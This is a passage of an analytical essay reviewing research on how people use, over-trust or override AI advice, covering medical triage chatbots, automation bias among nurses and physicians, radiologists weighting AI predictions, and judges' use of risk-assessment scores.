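Bean and colleagues' participants were acting out scenarios. Someone with real gallstones knows where it hurts, can answer follow-up questions that no scenario covers, and has more reason to read the AI's reply carefully than a participant paid £2.25. But a real patient may also be frightened, exhausted or eager to hear that nothing is wrong. The scenarios covered common conditions, and results might differ for rare ones.

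The models are also old. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are far more capable. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether users would benefit. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment by giving people models from 2025 or 2026. Several studies have tested newer models on parts of the problem, mostly without human users.

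*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, an OpenAI consumer product, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Those figures may partly reflect the format of the questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly replicated the test with five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models scored 70.1% with messages written as a patient might write them and 63.6% in an exam-like format. Both studies supplied the symptoms, so neither measured what a real patient would have left out.

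The closest study of how a conversation opens is *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, by Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026). They wrote four cases that begin with a vague message and become more serious as the patient says more, then tested GPT, Gemini and Claude models on them in July 2026. In 9 of 12 runs, the first reply gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions.

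In one case, a patient writes that they are vomiting and may have food poisoning. All three models replied with home care advice and warning signs of food poisoning or dehydration, and none asked about chronic illness or regular medication. The patient later turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped an insulin injection, so the vomiting could be an emergency. A patient who stopped reading after the diet advice would not have reached the point where this came up.

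The models did better when the danger was obvious. All three asked questions straight away when the opening message mentioned chest pain. When a patient revealed an unsafe plan, such as going to sleep and waiting it out, the models objected in 8 of 9 runs. So these newer models failed less from a lack of knowledge than from accepting the patient's harmless explanation before checking it.

A short instruction to ask questions first reduced the number of runs with premature advice from 9 to 0, but the models still didn't always ask the right questions. In the vomiting case, only one of the three asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply. The study is small, with each case run once per model and condition, and in the main test the scripted patients revealed the crucial facts on schedule whether or not anyone asked.

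### Systems that ask the questions

Doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask questions. An AI can do this too, and the most impressive demonstration so far is Microsoft's MAI-DxO. It asks questions and orders tests step by step instead of receiving the whole case at once. Several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and weigh what each further test would add against its cost. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, against 47% for physicians.

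These results show that an AI can start with little information and work out what it needs to know. This partly addresses the concern raised by the Oxford experiment, in which the models mostly relied on what users told them. The comparison with doctors is less decisive than it looks, because the physicians were generalists and a hospital would usually bring in specialists for cases this hard.

The simulation also leaves out both places where Bean and colleagues found losses. Its answers come from written case records, not from patients who may misunderstand a question, forget when the pain started or feel embarrassed. No one has to read the diagnosis and decide whether to go to hospital, either. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the simulation did not establish patient outcomes, and a hospital study is planned.

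There is better evidence that interviewing helps with real people's symptoms. *SymptomAI*, a Google study (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to one of five chatbots. One let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do, and the other four asked for more information before settling on a diagnosis. The researchers checked the results using cases in which participants later reported what a clinician had told them. The four interviewing chatbots were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. It made no significant difference whether they followed the questions taught in medical training or chose their own.

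In the Oxford experiment, the larger loss came after the models had named a relevant condition. The figures therefore don't quite support Breda and colleagues, who attribute the drop largely to incomplete or mistaken information from users. *SymptomAI* can't settle the matter because it scored the chatbot's list of up to five possible diagnoses, not what users concluded from it or did next. Users would still have to choose from that list, and the Oxford participants did badly with two or three possibilities.

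People seem to like being interviewed, even when it delays the answer. In a randomised comparison with 130 participants, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that users preferred a chatbot that asked for context and rated it as more helpful and better tailored to them. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which Google's health app offered to 5,960 US adults, found that people who used a structured interviewer more often felt prepared for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated its conversations as more comprehensive than a plain chatbot's but about equally safe. Feeling prepared has some value, but people can like a tool that doesn't improve their decisions, as the GPT-4o users in the Oxford experiment did.

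*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy et al., 2026) came closest to ordinary care. At a clinic in Boston, 100 patients typed their symptoms to AMIE, a Google system, up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE interviewed them, summarised what they had told it and invited corrections before suggesting diagnoses. At the end, it checked that the patients had understood. Its suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases.

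A physician watched every conversation live, ready to stop it, and talked to the patient immediately afterwards to correct any errors. The physicians never had to stop a conversation, but clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, every patient then saw a doctor or nurse practitioner, and there was no comparison group. The 90% is AMIE's own accuracy with real patients, but the safety record reflects AMIE, the watching physician and the appointment together, so it doesn't show how safe a chatbot is for someone alone at home with a headache.

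## How people come to accept the AI's mistakes

Physicians watched AMIE talk to patients so that they could catch its mistakes. The surgery's receptionist is supposed to catch her AI's mistakes too, but she also answers the phone, and over three months she has seen the AI get most messages right. Even an aligned AI that is usually accurate makes some unintended mistakes. Whether they reach a patient depends on her, and people in her position often fail to catch them.

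### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias takes two forms. An error of commission is acting on the AI's wrong advice, as when the AI marks a message about hay fever "today" and a receptionist gives it the last appointment. An error of omission is missing something the AI didn't flag, as when a message that mentions "pain down my left arm" sits in a routine pile that she never opens.

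An error of commission is easier to catch because the advice appears next to the message that contradicts it, so she only has to doubt the advice. Nothing draws her attention to an omission, and she would have to search for it among hundreds of messages that are almost all fine. Requiring her to double-check every "today" would catch the hay fever error but not the arm error.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of an omission on a hospital night shift. After hours of mostly false alarms, a nurse sees that a dashboard has tagged one patient as "low risk" and moves on. Minutes later, the patient's oxygen level plunges. The algorithm had missed that the patient's heart rate had been rising slowly all evening. The nurse could have seen the trend in the chart, but saw no reason to open it because of the tag.

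The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues offered an explanation for both kinds of error. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 paper on chatbots in infectious-disease medicine, quotes their argument that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about the information they have.

### Why people stop checking

People usually come to accept an AI's mistakes after it has built a good record. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt, with errors induced in one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

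People relied more on a tool they had seen fail less, but not blindly. A risk-neutral person who expected the tool to keep making errors at the same rate would have bid 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. Participants had to write their own prompts, so some may have doubted themselves more than the tool.

They also saw a summary of the tool's errors, which few people get at work. The receptionist knows only about the mistakes that she catches or that a patient or doctor complains about. If she checks less, she finds fewer mistakes, so the AI's record looks better to her and she has even less reason to check.

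Some people check less on purpose. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, users described adjusting their effort to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Others drifted into checking less. One participant realised this only when the AI cited an article that didn't exist, which they said "snapped me out of it".

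Even when the receptionist reads a message, the AI's mark affects how she reads it. If the AI has marked "pain down my left arm" as "can wait", she may start by assuming the pain is harmless and look for an explanation, such as a new exercise class. This is what psychologists call anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their own answer towards it.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes a test of this effect that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Orson Xu and colleagues had nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnose skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. People deferred to the AI more when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Even physicians did this, and they deferred particularly strongly when the explanation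 came first.

The explanations affected laypeople, medical students and physicians very differently. For laypeople, they improved diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation, but medical students deferred to bad advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu interprets this to mean that experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, whereas novices treat it as part of the evidence.

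If those two figures are percentage points and don't change with the AI's accuracy, then explanations help laypeople on average as long as the AI is right more than about 62% of the time. Most medical AI should be that accurate. But a good explanation leaves people who get a wrong answer worse off, and an honest AI explains its wrong answers as fluently as its right ones.

Longer tasks give people more to read without necessarily making them better at finding errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people verify the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. With a display that listed each step and added summaries, participants missed small errors that mattered. Other displays that focused on the steps gave useful context, but people could also use the steps to justify relying on the agent. A later interface spelled out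 the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy was not meaningfully better.

Checking also takes effort, and the return on that effort shrinks as the AI improves. Let *a* again be the AI's accuracy. Let *c* be what a check costs the receptionist in time and trouble, *q* the chance that a check reveals a mistake if there is one, and *B* what catching a mistake is worth to her. Checking a message is worth her while if

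(1 − *a*) × *q* × *B* > *c*.

When the AI's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, *B* has to double to keep her checking. At 99%, it has to be ten times what it was at 90%. This is a simplified version of a problem that the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, because they spend their effort on outputs that are almost always correct.

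Checking less is often sensible. An AI's packing list, for example, is not worth an hour of checking. But *B* measures what a caught mistake is worth to the person checking, and a missed heart attack harms the patient far more than the receptionist who checks the AI's output.

Paying her more would not fully solve the problem. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI in fields where errors have severe consequences, notes that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare targets, so *q* may fall as well. Even motivated reviewers can handle only a limited number of cases. If AI triples the number of applications that reach a review agency and better screening halves the agency's error rate, the number of harmful approvals still rises by half.

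The best direct evidence that a better AI reduces human effort comes from a recruitment experiment. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua mathematically modelled the trade-off between an AI's accuracy and its user's effort, then tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. According to Harvard D3, a research institute, each recruiter reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job, either without AI or with one that was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate. Recruiters with a lower-quality AI were less likely to select its recommended candidate automatically. Collins's commentary on the experiment, *Human-AI collaboration*, adds that those with a better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé. The recruiters knew how good their AI was supposed to be, so they may have been responding to its reputation as much as to its performance.

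### When a better AI lets more errors through

Suppose the surgery's AI improves from 90% to 95% accuracy. The receptionist still keeps 98% of its right answers, but she has relaxed, and her correction rate falls from 60% to 10%. For every 1,000 messages:

| | AI is 90% accurate | AI is 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| AI's wrong answers | 100 | 50 |
| Wrong answers she corrects | 60 | 5 |
| Uncaught AI errors | 40 | 45 |
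| Right answers she overturns | 18 | 19 |
| Joint accuracy | 94.2% | 93.6% |

The AI makes half as many mistakes, but more of them go uncaught. The receptionist also finds far fewer errors than before, which looks like an improvement.

These numbers are only an illustration, and the example works only if her vigilance drops sharply. If her correction rate had fallen only to 30%, 35 errors would have got through instead of 40, and joint accuracy would have risen to 94.6%. More errors get through with the new AI only if she corrects fewer than 20% of its errors, and joint accuracy falls if she corrects fewer than 22%.

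The share of all messages with an uncaught error is (1 − *a*) × (1 − correction rate). When the AI's error rate halves, more errors get through only if the share that the receptionist misses more than doubles. That can happen only if she was correcting more than half of the errors before. If she had corrected only 40 of the original 100 errors, 60 would have got through. The better AI makes only 50 errors, so fewer would get through even if she corrected none.

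The recruitment experiment supports the direction of the change in the example but not its size, since less effort doesn't have to mean a fall from 60% to 10%. Three experiments on health-care workers come closer to measuring what happens when the AI is wrong.

### Nurses and the red bar

In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant assessed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Participants performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

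The task had four versions. One had no AI help, one showed an AI prediction of the percentage chance that the patient needed urgent care, one had AI annotations that highlighted relevant patient data, and one had both the prediction and the annotations. Every version also showed the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, so participants always had the evidence they needed to question the AI.

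Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well participants distinguished emergency patients from the others when they had no AI. A loss of 100% means that participants were equally concerned about both groups, and a larger loss means that they were more concerned about the non-emergency patients.

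Morey, Rayo and Woods also described the experiment in AI Frontiers, where they report that the algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses handled easily on their own. The nurses and the algorithm seemed to have complementary strengths, but when a misleading prediction accompanied one of these cases, nurses consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference, even when they pointed to data that contradicted the prediction. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) explains that the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said overrode everything else. A different display might have had a weaker effect. Annotations alone helped and misled people in the same way as predictions, but less strongly.

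Morey and colleagues conclude that the AI changed how the nurses thought about the patients, and they do not think the nurses were lazy. Their follow-up analyses suggest that the nurses couldn't reliably tell when a prediction was wrong. This conflicts with the simple idea that overreliance is just a way to save effort.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, put more weight on a lack of scrutiny. They gave 1,372 people in three experiments an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. They call the result "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, overriding their intuition and their own reasoning. Participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users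 to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, a blog post that quotes Ars Technica's coverage.

Both explanations may be right, for different people or different tasks. Someone solving puzzles for a researcher has less reason to try hard than a nursing student assessing a patient as part of a course. The distinction matters in practice because better pay or a warning might make people try harder, but a nurse who has studied the chart and sincerely believes the patient is stable has no doubts that would prompt another check.

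The experiment is weaker evidence about experienced nurses, because only 12 of the 462 participants had a licence. It also reports results at the extremes, so how much harm such a tool would do on a real ward depends on how often its predictions are as misleading as the worst ones in the experiment. Morey and colleagues argue that developers should therefore test people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly, an approach they call Joint Activity Testing.

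### Physicians with flawed chatbot advice

Training in the weaknesses of AI might help people avoid accepting its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a study of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional resources and, if they wanted, recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o).

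The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive ChatGPT's unmodified recommendations. For the other half, they planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in then scored the answers for the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
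|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors lowered reasoning scores only on the cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. The drop may have been larger for physicians who looked at the advice, because not everyone did. NEJM Clinician, a medical news service, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

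The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it measures the harm of wrong advice compared with good advice. Physicians who were misled on a case might have got it wrong alone. The trial shows that wrong advice could still do considerable harm after 20 hours of training, but not that the training was useless, since every participant had taken the course. In a later trial of 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the researchers tested whether a behavioural nudge would help.

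Different tasks may explain why these physicians did so much worse with wrong advice while those in the dermatology study held steady. A doctor who has seen many cases of eczema can compare a picture with memory, but Qazi and colleagues marked written reasoning, where a doctor can easily adopt a chatbot's list of diagnoses or next steps. The physicians' experience may also have differed. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

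### Heart sounds and an AI that stopped working

An AI that fails on three cases out of six could still be broadly reliable. A newer randomised study, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026), examined whether physicians would notice if the AI stopped working altogether. Neely (2026) describes the study in *A human in the loop is not a control*.

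Neely reports that 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help while the researchers reduced its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. In the last block of cases, the researchers also deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard and what they saw. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

When the AI is always wrong, *a* is 0 and joint accuracy equals the correction rate, so the physicians corrected about 58% of the AI's mistakes in the last block. Some of those corrections may have been lucky guesses, and the mismatched cues could have made the cases harder regardless of the AI.

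More strikingly, only six of the physicians (12.5%) volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly. Many evidently overrode the AI in case after case without concluding that it had broken. A physician who had realized this could have ignored the AI for every remaining case, or reported the fault so that others stopped using the AI.

The experiment also tested cognitive forcing, a common proposal for reducing anchoring, by requiring one group to form its own view before seeing the AI's answer. This did not improve performance. In the final block, that group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first.

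This result is consistent with the dermatology study, in which people deferred more when they saw the AI's answer first. Deference is useful when the AI is right, so less of it doesn't guarantee greater accuracy. Deciding first also gives people an independent opinion but no way to tell whether it is better than the AI's. A physician who struggles to interpret a heart sound may write down a wrong answer and then find that the AI agrees. With only 48 participants, the 13-point gap could also be partly due to chance. The evidence is enough to doubt that deciding first is a dependable safeguard, but not to conclude that it does harm.

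Neely lists other limits of the study: it tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do. The researchers call the study initial evidence. Neely nevertheless doubts that a claims assessor or junior lawyer who approves an AI's output fifty times a day would do better than the physicians, who knew they were in an experiment.

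### From planted errors to ordinary use

In all three experiments, the researchers arranged for people to see AI mistakes rather than waiting for them to occur at their natural rate. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the cases that one group saw, the heart-sound researchers forced the AI to fail, and Morey and colleagues used a small set of cases chosen to include very misleading predictions. This is a sensible way to study rare events, because if an AI errs once in a hundred cases, researchers would need thousands of cases to learn much about how people respond to its errors.

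But the results mainly show how people respond when the AI is wrong. To estimate the harm in ordinary use, we also need to know how often it is wrong. Suppose an AI makes errors like those in the study by Qazi and colleagues in 5% of cases, and physicians score 28 points lower on those cases. Their average score would be only 1.4 points lower than with error-free advice. That could still be unacceptable if the 5% included the emergencies.

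People might also respond to errors differently outside the laboratory. Errors are rarer in ordinary use, so people may be less alert and catch even fewer of them. Models newer than GPT-4o make fewer mistakes, but people may also check their output less. On the other hand, planted errors may be harder to spot than natural ones if a researcher has made them plausible. Participants also had no real patient whose worsening condition might have alerted them, and no colleague to ask.

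*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, applies similar caution to an earlier mammogram experiment. In that experiment, the researchers first built up the AI's credibility, then gave radiologists wrong suggestions for 12 of 40 images. Radiologists in a real clinic would soon stop trusting an AI that was wrong in 30% of cases, so the experiment's combination of trust and error would rarely occur in practice.

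Studies of errors that the AI made by itself have less dramatic results. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model got 76 of them wrong, and people who saw its outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Yet when people saw the model's top two answers, their accuracy on the questions it got wrong was 5.3 percentage points higher than without help, though the difference was not statistically significant. Many of those who adopted a wrong answer would presumably have been wrong anyway. On the questions that the model got right, people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points.

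Natural errors do harm real patients, though. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. Clinicians therefore corrected about 75% of the errors, a higher rate than in the last block of the heart-sound experiment. The readings came from older software that gave a diagnosis without a chatbot's fluent arguments.

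The main evidence against widespread overreliance comes from *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA in real consultations. The researchers worried that doctors would adopt PreA's assessments, so they trained a classifier to tell the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who didn't. The classifier did little better than chance. There were also no significant differences in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. The researchers call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not adopt the chatbot's content directly.

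The comparison of notes is reassuring evidence that PreA didn't change the doctors' usual practice much. But if PreA's assessments mostly matched what the doctors would have written anyway, their notes would look the same whether they copied PreA or thought for themselves. Only the cases in which PreA was wrong could show which they did, and the comparison didn't analyze those cases separately.

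## How people reject or selectively override sound advice

The doctors who had PreA's assessments wrote much the same notes as those who didn't, which could also mean they ignored assessments that would have helped. Ignoring good advice can make decisions worse overall. If the surgery's AI is right 95% of the time and the receptionist overturns one in ten of its right answers, she adds more errors than she could prevent by catching every one of its mistakes.

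She might overturn the AI's correct answers because she distrusts AI in general and ignores its marks. She might use it willingly but misjudge how much a mark adds to what she has already read. Or she might follow it for most patients and override it for a few, such as the man she thinks exaggerates. Showing her the AI's track record could reduce her general distrust, but it wouldn't tell her how much a mark adds to her own reading, and it probably wouldn't change her mind about the man.

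### Distrust is a poor guide to behaviour

Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms them. Professionals may also object to a tool on principle. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed judges and other court officials about resistance to a tool that predicts reoffending.

People who say they distrust AI don't necessarily override it more. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos asked teachers in Greece how willing they were to let AI grade students' work (*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, 2026). The average answer was about −1 on a scale from −5 to +5, and the teachers rated the ethics of AI grading slightly lower. About three in four of the written comments that expressed reservations concerned moral matters, such as whether an AI could take account of a student's illness.

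The same study included an experiment with 1,339 teachers. Each saw an exercise with five answers, labelled right or wrong, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The proposed mark was always wrong, because the exercise had either four right answers and deserved 8, or one right answer and deserved 2. The researchers told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI, then asked each teacher what mark they would give.

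The researchers chose the supposed AI's marks to be wrong, so its outputs were not aligned and the experiment measures acceptance of bad advice. It also shows that people's willingness to override advice depends on whether the advice errs high or low. When the proposed mark was too low, teachers' final marks were about 1.4 points from the correct mark if they thought the proposal came from a colleague and 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues put the gap at 0.3 points, or 22% of the error when the proposal was attributed to a colleague. When the proposed mark was too high, attributing it to an AI rather than a colleague made no significant difference.

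Goulas and colleagues call a teacher's distance from the correct mark the "grading fairness gap". It measures error, and the experiment didn't compare groups of students. But it is still unfair to a student who deserved 8 if a teacher is less likely to correct a wrong mark because it came from a machine. Teachers did this even though their profession, on average, would rather not let AI grade at all.

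### How radiologists weigh an AI's prediction

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2023) reports an experiment on why experts make poor use of good advice. In it, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The AI, CheXpert, had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each condition. It was aligned only in the sense that it was accurate. When compared with the assessments of a panel of five experienced chest specialists, its predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists.

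When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's but were no more accurate on average. Only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate, so general distrust doesn't explain this. Agarwal and colleagues compared what the radiologists did with Bayes' rule, the correct way to combine evidence.

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The AI's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable its output is if the patient has the condition than if not. Agarwal and colleagues fitted this formula to the radiologists' answers:

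log(final odds) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(AI's likelihood ratio).

Someone who follows Bayes' rule gives full weight to their own reading (*d* = 1) and to whatever the AI's prediction adds to it (*b* = 1). The radiologists gave their own reading nearly full weight (estimated *d* = 0.88) but gave the AI's prediction only about a quarter of full weight (estimated *b* = 0.26). In the best-fitting formula, they also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

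Suppose one patient in ten has a certain condition. A radiologist finds the X-ray uninformative, so her estimate stays at 10%. The AI has detected a faint sign that she missed and puts the probability at 80%, which raises the odds 36-fold, from 1:9 to 4:1. Her own reading adds no information, so the right estimate is 80%. With the estimated weights, she ends up at 27%.

Now suppose she notices a shadow and puts the chance at 40%. The AI's prediction, which already reflects the same shadow, is 30%. If the AI has weighed the shadow correctly and she has no other information, she should lower her estimate to 30%. But 30% is three times the usual rate, so if she treats the prediction as new evidence, she will see it as another reason to suspect the condition. With the estimated weights, she goes up to 50%.

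| | AI detects a sign she missed | AI has weighed the shadow she saw |
|---|---|---|
| Her estimate alone | 10% | 40% |
| AI's prediction | 80% | 30% |
| Correct combined estimate | 80% | 30% |
| Her estimate with the AI | 27% | 50% |

The patient with the faint sign might go home without follow-up. The median radiologist chose as if a missed condition were twice as bad as a false alarm, which makes follow-up worthwhile when the probability of the condition is above about 33%.

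The numbers in these examples are invented, but the radiologists did behave like this. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although by Bayes' rule they should have lowered them. Their accuracy fell when the AI was uncertain and rose when it was confident that a condition was absent, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

The losses come from counting the same evidence twice. Underweighting the AI can't cause them by itself, because it moves a radiologist's estimate in the right direction but not far enough, so her decisions never get worse. "Trust the AI more" is poor advice because it helps with the faint sign but not with the shadow. If she gave the AI full weight and still double-counted the shadow, her estimate would be above 70%.

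Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. Individual results differed widely from the average, however, and 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues note that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicts who will benefit. According to their summary, Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) found that radiologists with a realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

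The radiologists were right not to defer completely. Their unaided readings contained information that the AI's predictions lacked, and an ideal combination of the two would have beaten 86% of them, compared with 78% for the AI alone. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, also reduced their errors by about 4%. A cloudy patch on an X-ray is probably pus if the patient has had a persistent cough. Without a cough, it is more likely to be blood, which raises the chance of cancer. A radiologist who knows whether the patient has had a cough may therefore have good reason to override the AI.

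### Judges and risk scores

Judges also get predictions from statistical tools and keep the final say, but they have more to consider than whether a prediction is correct. In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began scoring nonviolent offenders on their risk of being convicted of another felony. A low score came with a recommendation to keep the offender out of jail or prison. The tool was a simple points system, aligned at most in the sense that it predicted reoffending better than chance.

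Judges gave some weight to a risk-assessment algorithm's recommendations to keep offenders out of jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just on either side of the cutoff for this recommendation and found that those who just qualified were six percentage points less likely to be locked up. But judges followed the recommendation for only 44% of the offenders who received it. Nonviolent offenders as a group went to jail or prison as often as they had before the algorithm was introduced, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

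The overrides favored young offenders. Among offenders with the same score and the same sentence under the state's guidelines, those under 23 were six to seven percentage points more likely than older ones to avoid jail or prison. Young people reoffend more, so this leniency limited how much crime the tool could prevent. In the highest risk category, judges were about three percentage points less likely to spare Black defendants than white defendants. Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened racial disparities, but disparities grew in the courts that seemed to use it most.

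Following the tool strictly wouldn't have solved this. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, full compliance raised young defendants' chance of incarceration relative to older defendants by 15 percentage points, compared with an actual increase of 4 points. It may also have raised Black defendants' chance relative to white defendants by 3.7 points, though that estimate is less robust. In the version published in 2024, they conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but made sentences harsher for the young.

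Kentucky's experience suggests that judges sometimes believe a prediction and still don't act on it. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the state's courts scored defendants awaiting trial on 12 questions to predict whether they would miss court or commit a crime if released. Judges learned only whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In spring 2011, 90% of cases were low or moderate, but judges released the defendant without money bail in just 32% of those.

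That June, a new law recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The scoring stayed the same, so judges who already used the risk levels learned nothing new about any defendant. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) found that these lenient decisions still rose by about 50%. The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had been ignoring. Albright's 2025 revision accounts for this and attributes a 30% to 40% increase in borderline cases to the recommendation itself.

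Albright thinks that by recommending release, the legislature took on some of the blame judges would otherwise have faced for bad outcomes. A judge's mistake is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, but if the defendant is held because they can't pay bail, nobody learns whether they would have committed one. The data fit this explanation, though they don't show what the judges were thinking. If the explanation is right, a more accurate AI would do little to help someone whose main worry is being blamed for following its advice.

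Black defendants in Kentucky gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, according to the 2024 version of the paper. This was mainly because judges who handled more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. Such a gap can appear even if no judge treats the two groups differently. Suppose two judges each see 100 low-risk defendants. One has 20 Black and 80 white defendants and follows the lenient recommendation 80% of the time. The other has 60 Black and 40 white defendants and follows it 40% of the time. Then 50% of the Black defendants and 67% of the white defendants get the lenient decision. Training each judge to treat defendants equally would not close this gap, because both already do.

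### Were the judges rejecting sound advice?

Calling these overrides underreliance assumes that the advice was right, which people dispute. Defenders of risk scores point to their accuracy. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) cites research suggesting that statistical tools predict better than court officials who rely on professional judgement alone. It also notes the objection that the tools may preserve racial disparities instead of correcting them.

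Part of the dispute is about what the scores measure. The Virginia tool predicted convictions, which depend on whom the police arrest and prosecutors charge as well as on who commits crimes. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will have higher scores for the same behaviour, and even a tool that predicts convictions perfectly would then mispredict crime. The predictions were also weak. Stevenson and Doleac could explain less than 3% of the variation in reoffending even under ideal conditions, though the scores did separate many higher-risk offenders from lower-risk ones.

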